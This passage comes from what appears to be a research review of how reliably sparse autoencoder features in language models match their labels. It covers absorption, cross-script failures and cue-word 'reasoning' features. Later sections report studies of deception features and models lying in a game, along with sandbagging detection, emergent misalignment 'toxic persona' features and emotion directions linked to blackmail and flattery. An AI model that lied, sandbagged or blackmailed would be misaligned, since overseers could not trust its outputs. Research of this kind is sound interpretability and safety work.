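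Sampling beyond the strongest examples can reveal a feature's second meaning, but it can also add noise that hides the only meaning the feature has. Scoring a label takes little compute, so a pipeline could write one label from the strongest examples and another from the wider sample, then keep whichever predicts the feature better.

### Several descriptions for one feature

If a feature responds to several things, one label has to leave some out or become too vague to be useful. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf and colleagues give each feature five descriptions instead. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, group them by meaning into five clusters, and have Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts.

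One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic received descriptions such as quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The method always makes five clusters, so five descriptions don't by themselves show that a neuron has five meanings. For another neuron, nearly all the descriptions mentioned units of time, which suggests a single concept.

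Kopf and colleagues scored each description by having Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the feature's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score is the share of pairs, each with one written and one random text, in which the written text has the higher activation, so guessing would give about 0.5. They tested about 60 features per model. The last column of the table gives OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL and labels from another 2025 method for the other models.

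| Units | Best of five | Average of five | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The gain from 0.64 to 0.85 on GPT-2 XL compares the best of five descriptions with a single description. Picking the best of five raises any score. Descriptions borrowed at random from other neurons averaged 0.52, but the best of five averaged 0.65. The real descriptions beat that by 0.20, so part of the gain is real. A typical PRISM description was no better than OpenAI's label. Five different descriptions of that quality could still cover more of what a neuron does than one, but the score doesn't measure how much of the neuron's firing they cover together.

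Extra descriptions did not improve the scores for SAE features. Having fewer meanings could partly explain this, and the five descriptions of a Gemma feature were the most alike of any in the study. But the scores were low, so none of the descriptions predicted the features well, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons were easier to interpret than SAE features, the reverse of what Paulo and colleagues found. The scoring may be part of the reason, because Kopf and colleagues' formula, as written, counts a tie against the description, and SAE features are often exactly zero on both texts. This could also explain why the Gemma average fell below 0.5.

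PRISM is also slow, taking about nine minutes per feature on one high-end processor, or some 17 years for a million features. By default, it still uses only the top 1% of activations. When Kopf and colleagues used it to describe texts from the lowest quarter of the GPT-2 XL neurons' activation range, the best of five descriptions scored 0.69, barely above the 0.65 for random descriptions.

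## Features that stay silent on the thing they are named after

An auditor who uses a feature labeled "deception" as an alarm gets no alert when the feature fails to fire on a deceptive text.

Reading a feature's activating examples cannot reveal where the feature fails to fire on the thing it is named after. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 passages about coffee, and a feature labeled "coffee" fires on 300 of them and on nothing else. Every activating example will be about coffee, and the examples would look much the same if the feature fired on all 1,000. Sampling from the whole activation range doesn't help, because the feature doesn't activate at all on the other 700 passages. To find them, someone has to collect texts about coffee without using the feature, then check whether it fires on each one.

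Templeton and colleagues showed that the features they presented from Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the right texts, but found it harder to measure how reliably such texts made the features fire. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, described an attempt to measure this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to a feature's concept, and the researchers checked whether the feature fired on any token of the most relevant snippets. They could do this for three features, which stood for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, but the Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test.

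All three features did not fire on most of the snippets about their concept. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibers fail to regrow through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. Other features in the same dictionary did better. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept. The feature that responded most to the brain sciences snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people.

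### Wrong labels and unreliable features

When a feature doesn't fire on an example of what it is named after, the problem may be in the label or in the feature. If the label is broader than what the feature responds to, a narrower label fixes the problem. If the feature fires on some texts but not on others that resemble them in every way a person could name, no reasonable label will help.

The brain sciences feature may have the wrong label. Its published top examples include online comments that recommend books on neuroscience or ask whether to study it. A label such as "people discussing neuroscience as a subject" would not have covered the passage about nerve fibers. But the researchers tested the feature against its published label, so we can't tell from their result which of the two explanations is right.

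Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for higher activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts that shared whatever the excerpts had in common and varied only in the ways the excerpts varied. For a feature that fires on watermelons, the model generated sentences about a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating contest. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten generated texts on which it fires.

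In early trials, the researchers also gave the model an automatically generated label for the feature. The texts it wrote then activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general. A model given 15 examples did better without the label, which suggests that wrong labels cause some of the misses in tests that rely on them.

The method works only if the generated texts resemble the original ones, so the researchers had annotators check. The annotators saw several of a feature's activating examples and one further text, without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. The sample is small and covers only features with high interpretability scores, but poor generation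 is unlikely to explain most of the failures to activate.

In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight fired on none of the new texts. For three of them, this may be because the generated passages began right at the words meant to activate the feature, and features fire less reliably when little text comes before.

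These figures cover only features that passed a filter. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and if at least 90% of its own excerpts still activated it after being cut to about 20 tokens. Of 10,000 features sampled from the dictionary, 2,061 passed. The filter is reasonable, since a feature that needs a long context would otherwise look unreliable merely because the excerpts were short. But it also removes rare features and complicated ones. In a separate set of 112 smaller autoencoders, filtering raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The study doesn't show how often the excluded features stay silent on texts like their examples.

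Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, even though the filter was harsher on the larger ones. The decline held across seven autoencoder designs and remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes a feature fails to activate on the thing it is named after because another feature has taken over part of its function. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the way autoencoders learn.

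The main example concerns spelling. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds them together on the token "short". An autoencoder with one feature for each direction rebuilds this vector by firing both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the diagonal between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone by firing at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training penalizes total activity, so it favors the second. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay silent on "short", because firing would add the S direction twice.

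This works only because the word "short" always starts with S. If the two properties occurred independently, the diagonal feature would often be wrong. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the autoencoder's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

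The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in an early layer detects tokens that start with S quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81, and a reader who saw its examples would label it "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short", where a different feature that responds to variants of that word fires instead. The second feature's direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that component.

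To find out whether the model uses that S component, the researchers had it name the first letter of "short" and then switched features off. Switching off the "short" feature hurt the answer far more than switching off any other. The effect vanished when they repeated the test after removing the S component from that feature's direction. So the model did represent the fact that "short" starts with S, and the autoencoder had stored this information in a feature whose label would not indicate it.

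Absorption makes it hard to distinguish a wrong label from an unreliable feature. A correct label would be something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", but a labeler who sees only activating examples cannot discover the exceptions. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on seven of ten words starting with S, while other features cover the remaining three. The dictionary as a whole covers all ten words, but an auditor who relies on the main feature alone would miss three of them.

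Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely silent and one other feature clearly dominates. But all the cases they counted come from the first-letter task. Spelling is convenient to test because the right answer is always clear, but the results don't show how often a feature for deception or neuroscience misses cases in this way.

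The model's activations often contain information that its features don't fully capture. No autoencoder in the spelling experiments matched a simple classifier that Chanin and colleagues trained directly on the activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar gap for images. A linear classifier trained on the original representation reached an F1 of about 0.998 on a set of image categories, while the best combinations of SAE features from two autoencoder designs reached 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had more help from labeled data.

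### Features crowded out by competitors

Some autoencoders control sparsity with a fixed limit on the number of active features instead of a penalty. A TopK autoencoder scores every feature on an input, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A feature near the cutoff can be active on one input and set to zero on another because other features scored higher, even if its own score hardly changed.

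In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features go silent when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. In GPT-2, features closest to the cutoff dropped out after 94.1% of rewordings, and those farthest from it after 0.6%. Features that fire on at least half of all inputs were very stable. Among those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the share that survived a rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128. The researchers call this second group rare, but most features in large dictionaries fire even less often, and the study excluded features that fire on less than 0.5% of inputs.

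Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were less reliable and that allowing more active features per token improved reliability. But in the GPT-2 experiments, allowing more active features reduced reliability, and quadrupling the dictionary's size made almost no difference. The two studies used different models, filters and test texts, and the GPT-2 study measured activations averaged over a whole text. It remains unclear which setting makes features unreliable in general.

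Training can partly fix this. The GPT-2 team added a term to the objective that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, the survival rate for the less common features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The same change did not help Gemma 2 9B. The team also cautions that not every loss is a failure, because a feature that tracks particular words should become inactive when those words change.

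A feature that fires on a concept alone may also stop firing when another concept is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found this for some features in experiments on synthetic data. The effect was clearest with ten underlying concepts and weaker with 50 or 100, which is closer to a real model.

### Carrying over to other languages and to images

There is good evidence that some features respond to a concept well beyond the texts used to name them. Templeton and colleagues reported that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary in each language. Another feature fired on a misspelled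 variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid inputs. It did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so "errors in code" was a better label than "typos".

A labeler who had seen only English text about the bridge, or only Python, would have chosen a name that also fit very different inputs. These successes are unlikely to be due to chance. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as clear an example of text on its subject as one could find, and a few hand-picked features can't show how often labels fit new kinds of input.

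Some features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) located such features and identified a text's language by counting how many of them fired. This method was about as accurate as fastText, a standard language identification tool. A short English label often doesn't show whether a feature works in one language or many.

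### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran the most controlled test of this question. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so a sentence has the same words and meaning in either alphabet.

Karne took 300 sentences of news, educational and travel writing that professionals had translated from English into Russian and Serbian. Each sentence appeared in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Each version also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and recorded which SAE features fired.

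The features did carry meaning across languages. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

Karne then tested individual features. She chose those that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, and kept the ones whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on every other version of the sentence. The table shows how often it did not, at the four layers that Neuronpedia had labels for.

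| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on 7.3% of the English paraphrases and on an average of 30.1% of the Serbian versions. The failure rate there was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). This gap between the alphabets was absent at layer 16 and grew with depth. Karne found the same growing gap in smaller versions of the model, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, but did not test labels from other model families.

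The chosen features do often carry over. At layer 53, they fired on about 74% of the Serbian Latin sentences and 65% of the Cyrillic ones, but on only 4% to 5% of unrelated Serbian sentences.

### How much of the gap is real

The comparison between English and Serbian is not quite fair. Karne chose features that fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, then tested them on the English paraphrase and the Russian original, which reword those same texts. This choice partly explains the low failure rates in English and Russian, and Karne accepts that the measured gap is therefore an upper limit. But the selection also leaves out every feature that fires only on English, and those would presumably do worse on Serbian than the features in the table.

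The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. It is the stronger result, though smaller. Cyrillic text does break into more tokens, about 2.3 per word against 2.0 for Latin, but Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the two alphabets. However, that check used an average over all layers and did not include the failure rates themselves.

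A more serious limitation is that Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, which will usually be the closing punctuation. One feature labeled "political leaders" failed on the Cyrillic version of a sentence that begins "Hu encouraged developing countries". The feature could have fired on the name and stopped before the last token, and this would still have counted as a failure. Anthropic's researchers counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the snippet. Karne chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated sentences most clearly in the overlap comparison.

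The features active just before a model answers a problem may have little to do with the problem's topic. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active at that point in at least four of six languages. Many of the most consistent ones fired on the punctuation between the reasoning and the answer, or on the word that introduced the answer, such as "is" in English and "ist" in German. Features like these carry over very well between languages, but they reflect the structure of the text.

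The test also treats firing as all or nothing. In these autoencoders, each feature has a threshold below which its activation becomes zero. At layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop would be recorded as zero. Some of the failures may therefore be weaker responses to Serbian rather than a complete lack of response. Another feature may have fired in place of the missing one, as in absorption, but Karne did not look for substitutes.

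Karne checked by hand whether the failures were really misses. In a sample of 60, the label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences on which the feature had failed to fire. A feature labeled "mice" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, which is a true miss. A feature labeled "emergency preparedness" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, which is consistent with its label. Judged by that label, the feature was wrong to fire on the English and Russian versions.

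A large share of the failures come from labels that leave out part of what makes the feature fire. Karne worked alone, knew the layer and the alphabet, and checked only sentences on which a feature had failed. Without the same check on sentences where the features did fire, we can't tell how often a feature is silent on text that its label really covers.

The gap between the alphabets, however, does not depend on the labels. It was nearly the same with labels from Claude and from Gemini, and when Karne included features regardless of their labels. A feature that tracks meaning should respond the same way to two versions of a sentence that differ only in alphabet, so the problem seems to lie in the features themselves. Karne suggests that they work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web archive, Russian 6% to 7%,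 and Serbian less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin letters. The failure rates follow that order, but with only three languages, many other explanations would fit as well.

Karne proposes giving labelers examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond differently to translations of the same text. With either change, an auditor could learn that the "mice" feature is unreliable in Cyrillic. The feature would still fail to activate on Cyrillic sentences about mice, so detecting them would require another feature or a better autoencoder.

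## Features named after thoughts that respond to surface wording

Reasoning and deception are harder to recognize in a sentence than a mention of mice, so researchers who want a feature for one of them often collect texts that involve the process and texts that don't, then look for features that fire more on the first group. But the two groups also differ in wording. A model that works through a problem step by step often writes "wait", "but" and "let", and a feature that responds only to "wait" can separate such answers from other text without tracking the reasoning. The researcher still names the feature "reasoning" because they chose the groups to differ in reasoning.

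*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activity under truthful and deceptive instructions, picked the two features in each layer that differed most, and called such features "deception-associated". The most responsive ones were almost fully on under one kind of instruction and off under the other. Since the instructions use different words, this contrast can't distinguish a feature that tracks lying from one that tracks being told to lie.

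### "Reasoning" features chosen by contrast

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested names of this kind on six open models. Their reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of worked solutions to hard math problems and one of answers to general questions with the thinking written out. For comparison they used ordinary web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into 64-token pieces, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's d:

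d = (average on reasoning texts − average on web texts) ÷ pooled standard deviation

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset became the candidates. In the 14 main combinations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text. Several earlier studies had named reasoning features based on this kind of evidence.

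Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text merely because of phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". And it must keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. Choosing features by contrast tests only the first criterion.

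The candidate features may not track reasoning in general. If they did, the math and general datasets should yield many of the same ones, but in the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 shared only 11 to 32 features.

### Inserting a few tokens

To test the second criterion, the team found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three in a passage of 64 tokens. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and kept whichever had the strongest effect. They then compared the feature's activation on 500 altered passages with its activation on 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d. If a feature tracks reasoning, adding "wait" to a recipe should barely change its activation.

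In the main combinations, the insertion had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the candidates. Across all 22 configurations in the study, which include older models and other ways of ranking features, the range was 43% to 96%. The size of the effect varied a lot between models.

| Model | Candidates with at least a small effect | Candidates with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
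| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

With 500 passages in each group, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2, so even the small effects are probably real. But a small effect doesn't mean the inserted tokens explain most of what the feature responds to. For the Gemma 2 models, the evidence that candidates mainly respond to particular tokens is weak.

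Ma and colleagues also give the raw activations for one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The candidate features' average activation was 417 on web text, 550 on web text with a few tokens inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens seem to account for almost the whole difference between web and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure the tokens account for just over a third of the difference. A few very active features probably dominate the averages.

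### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidates hardly responded to the insertions. The team took up to 20 of these from each configuration and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to their names. For each feature, Gemini received the top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and generated a hypothesis about the pattern behind them. It then wrote two kinds of test text. Texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning counted as counterexamples if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. Paraphrases of those reasoning texts counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

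None of the 248 features tested in the main combinations met all three criteria, nor did any tested in the other eight configurations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to sentences of the form "To do this, I first need to". It fired on advice to hikers about crossing a mountain pass, but not on a reworded explanation of how image captioning works. Another responds to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, including instructions for packing china. A third fires on "I first" near adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly", even in a passage about stocking a break room with coffee.

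Some of these counterexamples are disputable. Working out what hikers must do before they can cross a pass is arguably a simple form of reasoning. The reworded texts also tend to drop the writer's account of what to do next, so a feature for planning one's next step could be expected not to activate on them. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment on each feature. The team did not run this second test on candidates that responded only weakly to inserted tokens, so some of those could in principle have passed it.

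### Why sparsity can favor the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might keep a word like "wait" and lose the rest. Suppose the activation vector for a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue of strength a, which always lies along the same direction. The other is a remainder of overall size b, which changes with the phrasing and the order of the steps and is spread at random over m other directions. All the directions are at right angles to one another, and the dictionary has a feature for each, so it could rebuild the vector perfectly.

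The sparsity penalty λ then lowers each feature's activity by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses little, falling from a to a − λ/2. The remainder is divided among m features with a typical activity of only b/√m each, so as m grows, most of them fall below the cutoff. On average, the share of the remainder's squared size that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) ÷ u, where u = λ√m ÷ 2b

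If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared size. The remainder keeps at most 48% when spread over 100 directions, 5% over 400 and 0.3% over 900. A similar result holds for TopK autoencoders. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require one feature to take over part of another's function.

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no fixed direction separate from the cue. If a model had one, the same arithmetic would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". The calculation also starts from a finished dictionary and ignores how training produces one. It explains how the experimental results could arise, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for the experiments.

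### Cues that are part of the process, and processes spread over many features

A cue word may be hard to separate from the reasoning it accompanies. A model that reasons by writing may find a mistake because it wrote "wait" and continued from there. Ma and colleagues accept that such words can be part of how reasoning is expressed, but they argue that a feature that also fires on "wait" in a recipe is detecting the word, whatever role it plays elsewhere.

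Steering could help settle whether these features contribute to reasoning, but the team tried it on only three. Raising each feature in turn lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract calls the changes minimal, which doesn't fit the first two figures. The team used a single, high steering strength, so the drops may only mean that the intervention damaged the model.

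It is also possible that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule this out, and work on deception gives the idea some support. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit" and trained a simple classifier on all of them. The classifier caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest answers, though catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of honest answers. But it learned from examples how much weight to give each feature, so it could work well even if many of the feature labels were wrong. The same number of features with unrelated labels might have done as well.

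The three criteria are strict, and features with more ordinary names might fail them too. In the GPT-2 experiments on rewording, many features with no particular connection to reasoning stopped activating when only the phrasing changed. Some of the failures in Ma and colleagues' last test may therefore reflect a general weakness of SAE features. Running the same test on a comparison group, such as features labeled "coffee", would help show how many. Still, the criteria match what an auditor would expect of a feature called "reasoning". Most of the counterexamples would not contradict the narrower label "first-person planning phrases".

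### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

Ronge and colleagues examined features with more concrete names when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public autoencoders, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

Tests supported the basic results. The feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" also fired on German and Japanese translations of a passage about coffee, and it fired more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. Tests also supported some abstract labels. When the researchers increased the activation of a feature labeled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", the model continued a neutral opening about summer in a sorrowful tone.

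Other features respond to strings of letters. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", fires on the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When the researchers turned this feature down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it used words like "casket", while the unaltered model wrote about a coffin. A feature labeled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also responds to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink is poison, but not on "coffee" alone.

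The labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, and the researchers wrote ten terms to suit each one, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own list than the other four did. This happened for only two of the five lists. Many of the terms fit more than one label, so some overlap was inevitable, but these labels would still be little help to someone choosing which feature to steer. Across all layers, more than 150 features have labels that mention coffee. Three of them share the label "references to coffee" and respond differently to the same passage.

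Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people are going to rely on the method for safety. The coffee case was also easy to check, because "coffin" shares letters with "coffee" but not its meaning, while a label such as "deception" has no equally simple test.

### A conclusion that rests on "deception" features

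In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used features with this kind of label to interpret a model's claims to be conscious. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. During the exchange, they steered features from the interpretability company Goodfire, including ones labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

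When Berg and colleagues turned down two to four of these roleplay and deception features at once, the model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials. When they turned the features up, it did so in 16%. If the model were roleplaying when it claimed to be conscious, turning the features up should have made the claim more common. They therefore suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experiences, but they do not claim that it is conscious.

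This argument works only if the features do what their labels suggest, and Berg and colleagues checked this in several ways. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Steering the features produced no claims of experience after three control prompts, including one that asked for ideas about consciousness. It also had little effect on how readily the model wrote violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages, which counts against the idea that turning the features down simply weakens trained refusals.

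The TruthfulQA result is the most direct support for the labels, but it has two weaknesses. A model can repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone, and comparing the model's answers with the features turned up and turned down doesn't show whether one change made it more truthful or the other made its answers worse. Berg and colleagues say they can't rule out that changing the features partly loosened the model's training to deny consciousness.

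DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had reported contrary evidence a month earlier in *The Secret Agenda*. They had 38 models play a game in which lying about one's team was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies, and only one, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The team then steered features in Llama 3.3 70B, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label Berg and colleagues also used. The model kept lying whether they turned this feature fully down or fully up. Turning down a feature about bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

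The two studies can be reconciled if the features respond to deception as a topic. A labeler who sees passages about cover stories and tricks will label the feature "deception", whether or not it plays a part in the model's own lies. Turning such a feature down could change how the model talks about itself without making it honest in a game. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results, which come from 2 to 30 trials per model, preliminary. They also consider that strategic lying may be spread over many features.

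Steering unrelated features under the same conditions is a useful control. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports a small test with Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers had told to underperform on purpose (sandbag). They steered five features related to sandbagging, five related to expertise and five unrelated to either. Steering recovered up to about a quarter of the model's true ability. Features with labels about deception, sandbagging or being evaluated did only slightly better than unrelated ones, and the results were mixed. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the feature's label.

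### Personas and emotions

Some psychological labels have stronger support. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concerns models that learn bad behavior on one narrow task and then behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The researchers first looked for features that would push a normal model toward this behavior, and only then chose a name for the most effective one. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because it fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around safety training by giving the model a new character to play.

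Because the researchers chose the feature for its effect, its importance to the behavior doesn't depend on its name. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Steering single features made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The name "persona" implies a character with stable traits, but much of this evidence would also fit a feature for the way villains talk.

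Emotion labels raise the same wording problem, despite researchers' precautions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average for the others, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral dialogue. They interpret the resulting directions as broad concepts of particular emotions, and report that these affect how often the model blackmails or flatters people.

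*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) showed that leaving an emotion's name out of a story doesn't remove the other clues in its wording. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if the word "grief" never appears. Barenholtz represented each story by averaging fixed word vectors, which reflect which words tend to appear near each other in general but ignore word order and context within the story. For twelve emotions, these averages ranked a story about the right emotion above a story about another one 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

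The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written from the same instructions. The result doesn't show that Claude's emotion directions are only word associations. Language models also did better than fixed vectors on several of Barenholtz's other tests. The comparison leaves out the directions' effects on behavior, which are better evidence that the model uses the directions than the stories are, although a direction made of word associations could affect behavior too.

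*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that, in ordinary text, emotion directions peaked on a token with no conceptual content in 51.5% of cases, compared with 66.0% for random directions. For 36 of the 171 emotions, that token was a bare number. The emotion directions therefore responded to some meaning, but a reader who looked only at the strongest example would find no emotion about half the time.

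## Why a high score does not show that the feature has been identified

A label can get a high detection score even if it would predict the firing of dozens of other features equally well, or if the feature reflects nothing the model learned in training. Even with an accurate label, an auditor could be wrong to treat the feature as the only one for that concept, or to conclude that the model has learned the concept at all.

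### Many features with the same label

Ronge and colleagues found three features in Llama 3.1 with the same label, "references to coffee". McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often features share a label, using 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia 70M. Researchers had labeled these features by hand, usually in three words or fewer, and had used only 235 distinct labels. Of the 722 features, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

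The 235 labels have an average of 3.07 features each, which understates the overlap for someone who starts from a feature. Although 129 of the labels appear only once, a few are shared by so many features that a feature picked at random belongs, on average, to a group of more than 20 with the same label.

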